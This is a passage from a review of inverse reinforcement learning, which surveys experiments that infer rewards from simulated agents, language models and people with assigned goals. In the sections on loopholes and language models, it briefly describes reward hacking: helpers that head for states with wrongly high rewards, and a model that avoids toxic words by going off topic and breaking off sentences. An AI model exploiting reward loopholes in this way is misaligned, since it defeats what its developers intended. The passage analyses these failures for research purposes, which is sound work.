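- The *sophisticated* agent discounted in the same way but took a longer and more dangerous route to avoid these temptations.
- The *overconfident* agent underestimated its chance of slipping and walked close to bad squares.
- The *underconfident* agent overestimated that chance and made long detours.

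Each planner also had a noisy version that chose its moves by the Boltzmann formula, which made twelve agents in all.

The researchers used a *value iteration network* to imitate these planners. Value iteration is a standard planning method that repeatedly calculates how good each square is from the squares around it. The network does ten rounds of this calculation with adjustable numbers, so training can make it plan well or badly. The same training procedure can also keep the network fixed and adjust the reward until the network's policy matches the agent's.

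Shah and colleagues tried two ways of learning the planner. In one, they trained the network on 7,000 policies from an agent, along with the true rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000 policies from the same kind of agent. In the other, they gave it no true rewards and assumed the agent was close to optimal. They first trained the network on 7,000 policies from a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies from the biased agent.

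For comparison, they also trained networks only on optimal agents or only on Boltzmann agents, and used these on all twelve. The score is the reward a helper would earn by planning perfectly with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the greatest possible reward. The table shows averages of the published scores.

| Method | Agents without noise | Noisy agents | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal agents | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
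| Network trained on Boltzmann agents | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network trained on the same kind of agent, with known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network that starts out optimal and adapts, without known rewards | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one. But on the agents without noise, the network with known rewards did no better than the network trained on optimal agents, even though five of those six agents had a systematic bias. The network with known rewards showed the clearest sign of having learned a bias on the noisy naive and noisy sophisticated agents, where it scored about 99%, while the network trained on Boltzmann agents scored 77% and 75%.

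Shah and colleagues suspect that assuming optimality did so well without noise because the task is forgiving. If the agent eventually walks to the best square, the helper only has to find that square and stay there. An inferred reward can be wrong about the other six squares and still score well, though its errors could show if the best square became unavailable.

The network was also an imprecise planner. With the optimal agent, an exact planner earned 98.1% of the possible reward, while the network with known rewards earned 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. But the exact planner earned only 8.7% with the Boltzmann agent, so it was not a general solution.

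The assumption of near-optimality was essential when there were no known rewards. Without the initial training on an optimal agent, the average score fell from 86.4% to 2.6%. The researchers also moved the walls, kept the rewards the same, and checked how well each method predicted the agents' moves. The version that scored 2.6% was the best predictor, getting about 69% of moves right, compared with 60% for the network with known rewards. It had found a planner and a reward that together explained the behaviour well, but the reward was useless to a helper, which is the problem described by Christiano and by Mindermann and Armstrong.

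To use the version with known rewards on a person, we would need thousands of situations in which we already know what that person wants. The person would also have to plan the same way in all of them, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

### Training on the wrong kind of agent

The two comparison networks were also tested on the type of agent they weren't trained on. The network trained on optimal agents scored 87.3% on new optimal agents and 8.5% on Boltzmann agents, while the one trained on Boltzmann agents scored 90.7% on new Boltzmann agents and 73.9% on optimal ones. The mismatch therefore lowered the score much less when the training agents were the noisy ones. This fits Skalse and Abate's proof that an observer who assumes optimality can't tolerate any error.

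It would have been hard to predict which agents the network would do poorly on. After training on optimal agents, it scored 86.7% on the noisy underconfident agent but only 7.0% on the noisy overconfident one. Testing on the underconfident agent alone would have suggested that the network handled noise and bias well.

*Human irrationality* studies the same problem without a neural network, so the errors can't come from a network's inaccurate planning. The experimenters created 20 random environments with ten states and two actions each, and 64 possible reward functions. They gave the agents different biases by changing one part of the value calculation at a time. For example, some agents overestimated their control over chance events, and others cared only about the best moment of an experience. The observer used exact Bayesian inference, and its score was the *log loss*, which is minus the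 natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. Lower is better, and an observer that considers all 64 rewards equally likely scores ln 64 ≈ 4.16.

An observer who wrongly modelled the agent as Boltzmann-rational did far worse than one with the correct model, and sometimes worse than one who ignored the behaviour. An observer with the wrong model can do worse than one who ignores the behaviour because it is often confident in its wrong inferences. If it gives the true reward a probability of only 0.1%, its log loss is 6.9. In one example, a myopic agent walks to a small reward nearby because it doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a large one. The observer who assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the large reward can't be much better than the small one.

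In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength was enough for the observer to do better than with the Boltzmann assumption. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a limited number of planning steps and a heavy discount on the future, gave better results than assuming no short-sightedness. This is encouraging for using psychology to improve the inference, although each simulated agent had only one bias and people have many.

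Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network to predict an agent's next action from its earlier ones. The network has the same difficulty with unfamiliar agents as inverse reinforcement learning, though it doesn't output a reward function. In the simplest experiment, each agent had fixed probabilities of moving up, down, left or right or staying put. The agents came from several "species", ranging in predictability from one whose members almost always made the same move to one whose members mixed their moves.

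Suppose an agent moves left once. By Bayes' rule, an ideal observer who has only met the predictable species should expect it to move left next time with 96% probability. An observer who has only met the unpredictable species should say 25%. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that their networks came close to these ideal predictions for the species they were trained on, and made worse predictions for the others. Both observers in this example saw the same move and would be well calibrated on their own species, so neither could tell from the move alone that the agent came from an unfamiliar species.

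A network trained on both species learned to identify an agent's species from its behavior. More varied training therefore helps if it includes the kind of agent the network is tested on. Another experiment mixed agents that had a small penalty for walking with agents that had a large one. When an agent walked a long way to an object, the network predicted that the agent would seek out that object again. The prediction was less confident when the agent took the nearest object, because the agent might just have been avoiding a longer walk.

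The network could also handle a new kind of event. Some agents could only see nearby squares and had to visit a star before collecting the object they wanted. When they reached the star, the objects occasionally swapped places. If this happened out of sight, the agents headed for the place where they had last seen their object. The network predicted this mistake even when its training data contained no swaps. The test agents were new individuals, but the researchers had trained them in the same way as the agents in the network's training data. Predicting how a familiar kind of agent responds to a new event is easier than predicting the behavior of an unfamiliar kind of agent.

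To get the network to report what the agents believed, Rabinowitz and colleagues had to supply the agents' own belief reports as training data. They acknowledge that people don't provide such rich access to their beliefs, and training on known rewards has the same problem.

### Biases that make rewards easier to infer

Bias also helped reward inference in the random environments of *Human irrationality*, as it had with the optimistic agent near the hole. When the observer had the correct model of the agent, every type of bias helped at some strength except the one that made agents weigh losses differently from gains.

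The same paper tests this on a simulated driver who has to merge between other cars. There were four possible reward functions, so guessing gives a log loss of ln 4 = 1.386. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, and the observer's log loss was 1.383, hardly better than guessing. With a driver who planned only three steps ahead, the log loss fell to 0.690. This driver usually merged too, but left the road to overtake when the reward function gave enough weight to speed, which helped the observer infer the reward.

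A second inference method gave a similar result. The cosine similarity between the inferred and true reward, which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.999 for the driver who planned three steps ahead and 0.350 for the one who planned seven. Planning with the reward inferred from the seven-step driver still earned 86% of the return available under the true reward, so measuring only the return would have missed most of the error.

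The paper suggests that people could learn to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. That might work for merging into traffic, where the robot's designers can tell the demonstrators what to do. It is less promising for recovering values, since we would have to know how people's real biases work before we could learn anything extra from them.

### Going straight from behaviour to reward

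Supervised reward inference avoids the clumsy planner. Schwarzer and colleagues used a network with two parts. The first compresses the records of an agent's behaviour into a short numerical summary of the task, and the second uses this summary to predict rewards. The first part only has to run once per task, which saves a lot of computing when a helper later needs rewards for millions of states.

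The experimenters choose which states to label separately from the behaviour. An agent's movements may show where it wants to go but miss most of the states the helper will visit, so the labels can cover those states.

Most of the tests used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In the reaching task, the arm has to move to a goal, and in the pick-and-place task it has to carry an object there. The demonstrations were bad in several ways:

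- *Noisy* demonstrators moved towards the goal but took a random action some of the time, up to 87% of the time in one test.
- *Psychic* demonstrators moved precisely to the wrong place. The offset followed a fixed rule, and in the extreme case they went to the mirror image of the goal.
- *Hard* demonstrators circled around a wrong position.
- *Gesture* demonstrators reached towards the place where the object should go, but never touched the object.

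The score is 1 if the helper finishes at the goal and 0 if it ends no closer than it started. On the pick-and-place task, a helper that learned from gestures scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for a helper trained on the true rewards and 0 or less for methods that imitate the demonstrations. This is impressive because Boltzmann-based methods would have inferred from the gestures that the arm movements were themselves the demonstrator's goal.

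But the network needed only the position of the goal from the gestures. It had already learned from its training tasks that the demonstrator wanted an object moved there. If a new demonstrator had pointed at the same place to warn the robot away from it, the network would probably still have sent the robot there with the object. It could interpret gestures because it had seen many agents use them in the same way.

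The network did much better with demonstrators whose errors were consistent than with very noisy ones. If a demonstrator always goes to the mirror image of the goal, an observer who knows this rule can work out exactly where the goal is. Random moves destroy information about the goal that training cannot recover.

The next table shows how the scores depended on the amount of training data when the demonstrators circled the wrong position. Each task is one goal with 100 demonstrations.

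| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reaching | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 320 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Helper trained on the true reward | | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Adding more tasks helped more than adding more labels per task. A network trained on 1,280 tasks with 100 labels each (128,000 in total) beat one trained on 80 tasks with 10,000 labels each (800,000 in total). Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that people could collect enough data by hand for simple tasks such as reaching. Learning human values would presumably take many more examples than learning the position of a goal.

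The researchers also tried a version of their method on the gridworlds of Shah and colleagues. It scored close to the maximum with all twelve agents and matched or beat the earlier method with known rewards in every case. They think it did better because it never has to build a planner and then work backwards through it. If so, the disappointing results from 2019 were mostly due to the network, not the idea of learning from known rewards.

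In all of these tests, Schwarzer and colleagues drew the training and test behaviour from the same distribution, as their theorem requires. The near-perfect scores on the gridworlds therefore show that a network can learn how a particular kind of agent behaves, given thousands of labelled examples of that kind. They don't show how well it would do with another kind of agent, and the older networks' scores of 7% and 8.5% suggest that its score could drop severely.

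### Rewards with loopholes

Some of the inferred rewards in the robot tasks led the helper to the wrong place. This happened when the labelled states didn't cover everywhere the helper might go. The network sometimes overestimated the rewards for unlabelled states, and because the helper looked for the highest reward it could find, it could end up in one of those states.

Suppose the labelled states cover everything at Ana's canteen counter but nothing in the kitchen. The network correctly gives salad a reward of 1, but happens to predict 1.5 for standing in the kitchen. The helper will take Ana to the kitchen and leave her there without lunch. This can happen even if the network's average error is tiny, because one wrong prediction is enough if the helper can find it. This is why the theorem for supervised reward inference requires labels that cover every state the helper could reach.

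The pick-and-place task was especially prone to this failure. Its reward includes precise bonuses for grasping the object and a sudden large bonus for success, which are hard for a network to fit.

A method that imitates behaviour can limit such damage by staying close to the demonstrations. Schwarzer and colleagues can't do this, because their demonstrations may be only gestures or may go to the wrong place. They suggest keeping the helper near states that have labels, or adding labels for the states it visits during training. Adding labels is easy in a simulator, where the experimenter can look up the true reward. With people, someone would have to notice that the helper had found a loophole and say what the reward should have been.

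### Agents that weigh several values

The experiments so far treat an agent's wants as a single reward function. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) splits that function into named values. The method learns a separate reward function for what each value means in a given setting, and how much weight each agent gives that value. For example, a driver's total reward might be 0.7 times a reward for safety plus 0.3 times a reward for speed. The method learns from demonstrations and from comparisons between pairs of behaviours.

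They tested it on a simulation of firefighters and on drivers choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. In the road network, the values were correlated, which made the weights harder to learn. If the fastest road is usually also the safest, drivers will take it whether they care more about speed or safety. Only choices between speed and safety reveal much about the weights.

Named values have a practical advantage, since people can read the result and object to it. Ana may not understand a list of rewards for thousands of states, but she can tell an observer that she doesn't value speed more than safety. However, the method starts with a list of relevant values and assumes that agents add them up with fixed weights. People may care about something that isn't on the list, or refuse to give up one value for any amount of another. Experiments on simulated agents that follow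 the weighted sum can't test how the method would handle such people.

### Language models whose training reward is known

Language models are more complicated test agents than those in gridworlds. Researchers at Imperial College London trained small models to avoid toxic language, using an existing toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to infer that reward from the text the models wrote. They gave each model the same prompts before and after training, assumed that the later text was better, and fitted a reward function that gave it higher scores.

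This test is more realistic in one respect, because the planner emerged from the model's training and nobody wrote it. But the researchers knew which text came from the trained model and could compare it with an earlier copy, whereas there is no copy of Ana from before she had any values. The classifier also may not represent the model's real goal, since training on a reward doesn't guarantee that the model will pursue exactly that reward.

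*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) used two models from the Pythia family, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The inferred rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. The true reward was slightly less accurate, so a perfect copy of it would have scored lower than the inferred rewards did. These figures therefore don't really measure how well the method recovered the true reward.

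The researchers also used the inferred rewards to train fresh models. For the smaller model, the original training had reduced the rate of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.7%, and training on the inferred reward reduced it to 6.2%. For the larger model, the original training had reduced it only from 23.7% to 22.2%, so reaching 22.3% with the inferred reward is weak evidence of success.

Joselowitz and colleagues saved 60 reward functions during a single inference run. Eight of them classified sentences about equally well but gave quite different scores, with some mainly punishing toxic text and others mainly rewarding harmless text. They regard this variety as a strength because it could reflect the range of human preferences. That seems too generous. The model was trained with a single classifier, so the differences show which aspects of the reward the data did not determine.

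Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, dealt with this ambiguity by assigning a probability to each possible reward and updating these probabilities over five rounds of data. After each round, they trained a model on the average inferred reward. The reward from the first round had loopholes, like some of those in the robot tasks. The model learned to avoid toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off mid-sentence. When trained on the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the true reward.

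The range of plausible rewards also narrowed with each round. This is weaker evidence, because Bayesian estimates usually narrow as data accumulate, even when the underlying model is wrong. The training result is more convincing because the researchers could compare it with training on the true reward. In a second test, on helpfulness, the inferred reward picked the better of two answers about 73% of the time, so the method may work less well for subtler goals.

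Bou and colleagues also found that their method's uncertainty was higher for text that differed more from its training data, with a correlation of 0.989. This is almost automatic because their reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, and uncertainty about the weights matters more when the features are extreme. High uncertainty is still a useful warning about unfamiliar behaviour, though it wouldn't help with the smokers whose complaints look familiar but mean something different.

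When the true reward is known, researchers can also check whether a good classifier is close to it. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) gave extra weight to pairs of texts that the inferred reward ranked wrongly or scored almost equally. They measured the result with a version of the STARC distance that runs from 0 to 2.

| Version of maximum entropy IRL | Classification score (F1) | Distance from the true reward |
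|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on pairs that true toxicity labels show to be wrong | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Extra weight on pairs that the method itself finds difficult | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The version with the best classification score was the furthest from the true reward. Patel and colleagues write that it was the closest, but their own figures show the opposite. The closest version used true toxicity labels, and nobody has such labels for human values. A researcher who didn't know the true reward would naturally have chosen the version with the best classification score.

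In a further test, training a model on a reward inferred by their method reduced its rate of toxic output to about 6%, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward. An inferred reward can evidently help reduce toxicity while differing from the true one in ways that might matter for another task.

Developers who want a model to learn from people have no true reward to compare with the inferred one. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a method for this situation that infers a reward from demonstrations, using a small set of named features that the developer chooses. The developer can read the features' weights and judge whether they seem sensible. But a reward that looks sensible could still be as far from what people want as Patel and colleagues' best classifier was from the true reward, and the developer couldn't measure how far off it was.

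## Experiments with people who were given a known goal

Sampled agents have an artificial reward function and an artificial planner. When experimenters give real people a goal, only the reward is artificial, and the planning includes human biases and mistakes. The experimenters tell participants how a game awards points, often pay them according to their score, and record what they do. They then run the inference method without the scoring rule and compare the reward it infers with that rule.

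The design also produces pairs of human behaviour and known reward, which Schwarzer and colleagues suggest using to train supervised reward inference. The pairs could also help estimate how much the rewards behind the same behaviour differ between people and sampled agents, which nobody can measure just by watching people.

### Induced values

The idea comes from economics, where Vernon Smith set it out in *Experimental Economics: Induced Value Theory* (1976). To test a theory of how markets set prices, an experimenter has to know how much each buyer values the goods, but those values are as hidden as Ana's. So Smith had people trade something worthless in itself and promised each buyer a stated amount for every unit they bought. If the experimenter will pay Ana €5 for a token and she buys it for €3, she keeps the €2 difference. The token is therefore worth €5 to her, as long as she prefers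 more money to less.

Smith recognised that this could go wrong. Thinking and trading take effort, so a small payment may not be worth it. People may enjoy winning points for their own sake, or care about how much other players earn. Each of these adds something to a participant's reward function that the experimenter didn't choose.

Assigning a goal lets an experimenter estimate β separately from the gap between the dishes. Ana's ten lunches, eight of them salads, gave only the product, β × gap = 1.39. Suppose the experimenter pays her to take salad, so that it is worth exactly 1 more than cake, and she again takes it eight times out of ten. The gap is 1, so β must be 1.39. If she later takes salad seven times out of ten when nobody is paying her, β × gap is ln(7/3) = 0.85, and the observer can infer a gap of 0.85/1.39 = 0.61. This assumes that β stays the same when she is choosing for herself.

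### Measuring how reliably people choose

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tried this kind of calibration with seven people. The participants moved across a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles towards a corner, and an assigned reward function set the points for each of the four colours. For each of five reward functions, every participant gave five demonstrations and chose the better of two paths in five comparisons. The researchers made the controls slippery, so demonstrations were harder to give than comparisons.

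Before inferring one of a participant's reward functions, the method estimated β from their behaviour under the other four. This led to lower regret than the common default of β = 1 when participants gave demonstrations, but made little difference when they gave comparisons, because they chose almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the method could select the type of feedback, presumably because its estimates reflected that a participant's comparisons were more reliable than their demonstrations.

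This directly tests whether a method can recover a reward from human behaviour, and the result is encouraging. But it comes from seven people using deliberately awkward controls, which mostly cause the random slips that β is designed to describe.

In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. Suppose salad is worth 1 more than cake to Ana, but she takes cake by mistake. An observer who assumes β = 1 multiplies the odds that she prefers cake by about 2.7. One who assumes β = 5 multiplies them by about 148, and will need a lot of evidence that she prefers salad to correct the error. Underestimating β made the observer more cautious and barely affected regret, though the inferred values were further from the true ones.

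Their simulated agents with systematic biases are more relevant to human values. When an agent was short-sighted, the best-fitting β was about the same across reward functions, so an estimate from one goal could be used for another. When the agent was optimistic about chance events, the best-fitting β varied much more, and estimating it was no better than using the default. So a β measured on assigned goals may not suit a new goal, even for the same person in the same kind of environment.

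### Learning what people wrongly believe

Some mistakes come from false beliefs about how the world works. Suppose Ana wrongly thinks the lift is quicker than the stairs. An observer who assumes she knows which is quicker will conclude from her trips in the lift that she doesn't care much about salad. But if the observer knows that an experimenter has paid her to get salad, the observer can infer that she is wrong about the lift.

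Reddy, Dragan and Levine (*Where Do You Think You're Going?*, 2018) applied this idea to Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Twelve people played with nine different landing sites. Because the researchers knew the goal, they could search for the version of the game's physics under which each person's play would have been closest to optimal.

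The researchers needed several landing sites because with only one, and so only one known goal, the method could explain any behaviour as the result of the player believing that every action led straight to the flags. That belief can't explain why the player acts differently when the flags move.

The best-fitting version of the game ran more slowly than the real one. The researchers used this slower version to help the players. When someone pressed a key, the software worked out where that action would have taken the spacecraft in the slower game, and chose the action that would come closest to that result in the real game. Players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

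The improvement shows that the inferred physics was useful, but not that the players believed it. Reddy and colleagues took it as a reason to trust the beliefs they had inferred, but a player who knows exactly how fast the spacecraft falls and can't press the keys in time would also play better in a slower game. The help also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which might make landing easier whatever the player believed.

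The experiment with people also didn't test whether the method could infer a hidden reward. Reddy and colleagues tested that only on simulated users who had wrong beliefs about what their controls did. Standard maximum causal entropy IRL failed to learn these users' rewards, but succeeded when it used the beliefs that Reddy and colleagues' method had learned from tasks with known goals. Another method, which tried to learn beliefs and rewards together without known goals, did better than guessing but much worse than Reddy and colleagues' method.

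### How people judge behaviour

When developers learn from comparisons, they also usually assume that people prefer whichever clip of behaviour collects more reward while the clip lasts. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) compared this assumption with the alternative that people prefer the clip with better decisions. They measured this by the clip's regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones available.

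Suppose one clip shows Ana starting down the stairs and another shows her getting into the lift, and both end before she reaches the counter. She hasn't eaten anything in either, so both clips have a total reward of 0 and the usual formula predicts that people will be evenly split. But the stairs are worth 0.72 and the lift 0.36, so taking the lift has a regret of 0.36. With β = 1, the regret account predicts that 59% of people will prefer the stairs clip.

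Knox and colleagues taught people the scoring rule of a simple delivery game and asked them to compare clips of it. Knowing the rule allowed the researchers to calculate the reward and regret of every clip. Regret predicted people's answers better than reward did. Reward functions inferred by assuming that people judge by regret also led to behaviour that scored better under the assigned rule. The researchers also proved that unlimited comparisons would identify an equivalent reward function if people judged by regret, but would fail to do so in several situations if people judged by total reward.

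People who judge by regret, though, have to know roughly what the best action would have been. That is reasonable to expect in a small game, but less so when they compare two careers or two ways of running a hospital.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead tried to move people towards the model. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI systems on such comparisons.) One study showed people the quantities that they would compare under the model, another trained them to follow the model, and a third changed the wording of the question. All three interventions significantly affected people's answers.

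Showing people the quantities is only possible when the experimenter already knows the reward function, so it can't help discover an unknown one. Training and rewording are more practical because a developer can use them without knowing what a person wants. But they don't help with behaviour from everyday life, such as Ana's past lunch choices, which happened without either intervention. The interventions aim to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. Experiments with an assigned score can't fully test this because they don't measure the participants' own values.

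### Planning depth that changes with the situation

Most IRL methods assume that people take all future rewards into account. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces state-conditional adversarial IRL (SC-AIRL), which allows for people looking further ahead in some situations than in others. The paper tests the method on two games that people played in real time.

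In the pedestrian game, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross a series of roads. They earned points for moving forward and for finishing early, and lost 100, 500 or 1,000 points for colliding with a car, depending on its colour. They took a quiz on the rules before playing and received a bonus that depended on their score. In the highway game, which an earlier study had run with 47 people, players overtook other cars on a three-lane road and earned points at a rate that grew with the square of their speed.

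For each participant, SC-AIRL learns one reward function and four policies that share it. The policies differ in how many steps of reward they add up explicitly during training: 2, 3, 5 or 10 in the pedestrian game, and 12, 16, 20 or 24 in the highway game. A separate network estimates the value of all later steps. Another network, the *router*, weights the four policies based on the current situation.

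The researchers kept some maps and traffic scenarios out of the training data and used them to test how often each method's most likely action matched the participant's. The first row of the table shows the score from always predicting the most common action, which was moving forward in the pedestrian game and doing nothing in the highway game.

| Method | Pedestrian game | Highway game |
|---|---|---|
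| Always predict the most common action | 41.4% | 79.4% |
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mix of depths that stays the same within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| SC-AIRL | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Network that copies actions | 68.9% | 79.4% |

SC-AIRL predicted people's behavior clearly better than standard adversarial IRL. In the pedestrian game, most of the improvement came from limiting the depth, and letting the depth vary with the situation added another three percentage points. In the highway game, about half of the improvement came from varying the depth within an episode.

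The simpler method of copying was more accurate than inverse reinforcement learning in both games, and in the highway game so was predicting that the driver would do nothing. The inferred reward isn't necessarily wrong, since a less accurate method can still produce a reward function that is useful elsewhere. But in that case the evidence for the method should come from the reward rather than from its predictions.

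Kim and colleagues compared the inferred reward with the rewards inferred by other versions of adversarial IRL, but never with the score that participants were playing for. The average correlation with standard adversarial IRL was about 0.75 in the pedestrian game and 0.86 in the highway game, nearly as high as between repeated runs of SC-AIRL itself. The methods therefore produce similar rewards, but those rewards could all be wrong. Kim and colleagues don't treat the inferred reward as the participants' true reward.

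Real outcomes also helped the inference, because the researchers added their own rewards at the end of each training episode, including a bonus for crossing successfully and a penalty for collisions. In the pedestrian game, the inferred reward favoured moving forward over waiting in all ten kinds of situation the researchers examined, even on the road with a car very close. Participants, however, waited more often than they moved forward in six of them. The inferred reward may not have needed to discourage walking into cars because the added penalty already did.

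The SC-AIRL policy predicted participants better but crossed the road less reliably than the policy from standard adversarial IRL. Participants crossed successfully in 52% of the held-out episodes, the SC-AIRL policy in about 60%, and the standard policy in about 79%. The SC-AIRL policy is therefore better suited to a driverless car that needs to predict pedestrians, and the standard policy to a system that helps them cross, though the added rewards make it hard to say how much of the standard policy's success came from the inference.

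### What the depth measures

The researchers also compared inferred planning depth with participants' personalities. In the pedestrian game, people with higher anxiety scores varied their depth less from one situation to another (correlation −0.30), but the correlation fell to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for their game scores.

The researchers compared people's impulsivity with how much their depth changed near another vehicle. On average, people used shallower policies near cars in the pedestrian game and deeper ones in the highway game. More impulsive people seemed to change in the same direction, but by more. After adjusting for game scores, the correlation between impulsivity and the change in depth was 0.42 in the highway game and −0.25 in the pedestrian game, where it was not statistically significant.

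Kim and colleagues checked these measures with a parameter recovery test on synthetic players built from the fitted models. The refitted router did well at recovering the ranking of players by their change in depth, with a rank correlation of 0.90 in the pedestrian game and 0.77 in the highway game. The correlation was only 0.59 for how much depth varied in the pedestrian game.

They then made synthetic players whose depth didn't depend on the situation. They still measured more than half as much variation with the router as before, and this false variation correlated at −0.24 with the anxiety scores of the people the players imitated. The link with anxiety could therefore come from how often people use each depth overall rather than from how they adapt to a situation. The link also depended on how long the router trained. When training stopped at the point where the router's predictions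 were best, the correlation shrank to −0.08.

This check covers only the router. The synthetic players followed fixed policies that SC-AIRL had already learned. The researchers didn't test the whole method on agents built with a reward function the researchers had chosen, so the study doesn't show that SC-AIRL can recover a known reward from artificial agents or people.

The depth also may not correspond to how far ahead someone is thinking. If the network's estimates of later rewards were perfect, all four policies would receive the same training signal on average, so the differences between them depend on errors in those estimates. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose more randomly near cars could appear to change their depth there. They suggest testing the measure by putting people under time pressure, which should make them plan less far ahead.

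### Assigned goals and people's own goals

Participants' own preferences still affect their choices when an experimenter gives them a goal. Suppose an experimenter pays Ana to choose salad, intending to make it worth 1 more than cake, but she likes cake more by 0.3. The real gap is then 0.7. If her true β is 2, she will take salad about 80% of the time, and an experimenter who thinks the gap is 1 will infer a β of 1.4. If the experimenter uses that β when Ana later chooses for herself, they will estimate her preference for cake at 0.43 instead of 0.3.

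Larger payments would make such preferences matter less, but experiments often pay little for a good score. In the pedestrian study, the bonus was at most about $3.60, out of a typical total of $11 to $18. A participant who got bored, or who wanted to see what happened when a car hit them, lost little money. The researchers excluded people whose performance was far below average, which would catch someone who ignored the score but not someone who only partly cared about it. If an inferred reward differs from the assigned score, it can therefore be hard to tell whether the method failed or the participant wanted something else.

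People may also plan differently when the consequences aren't real. In the highway game, 72% of episodes ended in a collision. Players lost 200 points for a collision, but at top speed they could earn them back in about a second and a half. Reckless driving may have been sensible under that rule, so an estimate of how carefully these people plan in the game would be a poor guide to how they plan on a real road, where a crash could kill them.

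The difference could be even greater for the values people care about most. Participants given a scoring rule know exactly what counts, and they usually find out within seconds how well they did. Someone deciding whether to have children has to work out what they want, and may wait decades to learn whether they chose well. Habits and temptations that build up over years are also unlikely to appear in a two-hour session. Suppose Ana's β is 1.39 when she is earning a bonus but half that when she chooses her own lunch. Her seven salads out of ten would then mean a gap of 1.22, twice what the observer inferred using the β from the paid trials.

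Experimenters can also assign only goals that they can write down as a score, which nobody can do for human values in full. Recruiting more participants wouldn't fix this, but experimenters could vary the goals and the stakes much more than they have so far. They could pay the same people to pursue a goal that fits their habits and then one that conflicts with those habits, or raise the bonus tenfold, and check whether the same planner still describes their behaviour. If the planner changes from one assigned goal to another, there is little reason to expect it to hold for goals that people choose themselves.

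## Studies that infer people's own values

When Ana chooses her own lunch, nobody has set her a goal, so researchers can't compare the reward function they infer with a scoring rule. They have to rely on indirect checks:

- *Held-out choices.* They set aside some of a person's choices and test whether the inferred reward predicts them.
- *New settings.* They test whether the reward predicts what people do after their options or surroundings change.
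- *Self-reports.* They compare the inference with what people say about themselves.
- *Human judges.* They show the same behaviour to other people and compare the judges' inferences with the method's.

Each check catches some errors, but a method could pass all four and still be wrong about what someone values.

### Predicting the next choice

Predicting held-out choices is the easiest check to run, because it only requires more of the same data. But a wrong reward function can predict choices very well. Steinhardt and Evans, two AI researchers, give the example of someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes this person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the correct goal but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it might miss two days and score 98%, so a researcher who chose between them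 by accuracy would keep the wrong model.

Steinhardt and Evans suggest that the correct model of a person's goal may not predict their behavior best. They find it reasonable to expect that it eventually would, because the details of behavior can reveal the goal. For example, someone studying for an exam rereads the chapters they got wrong, while someone reading for pleasure probably doesn't. But the same expectation failed in language modeling. Linguists think that sentences have a tree structure, yet language models that ignored the trees predicted the next word better than models that used them.

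Short records make long plans even harder to recognise. Internet companies mostly have brief snapshots of many people, which make it hard to work out what any one person is doing. If a candidate gains two points in the polls after a speech, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her and 4% away. If 40% of the canteen's customers take cake each day, they may always be the same people, or everyone may take cake two days in five. Even companies that follow one user for years mainly see what happens online. They might record a student reading Wikipedia every night, but not the exam the student passes or the internship that follows.

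A complete record of behaviour can mislead too. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, Alice has nine days to write a paper and relaxes until the last one. Writing it lowers her utility by 1, and finishing later is very slightly worse than finishing early, so a perfectly rational person would write the paper on the first day or never. They ran Bayesian inference on her behaviour with two models. The first allowed only random errors, and after six days it gave a very high probability that the paper was worth less to Alice than the effort. The second also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and never became confident that she didn't care. Alice was still relaxing on days seven and eight, so the first model would have passed a held-out test on those days.

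### Predicting what people do when things change

Predicting what people do when their circumstances change is a harder test. If someone offers the person with the boring task a shortcut to the goal, the model in which they enjoy boring tasks will wrongly predict that they keep doing the task.

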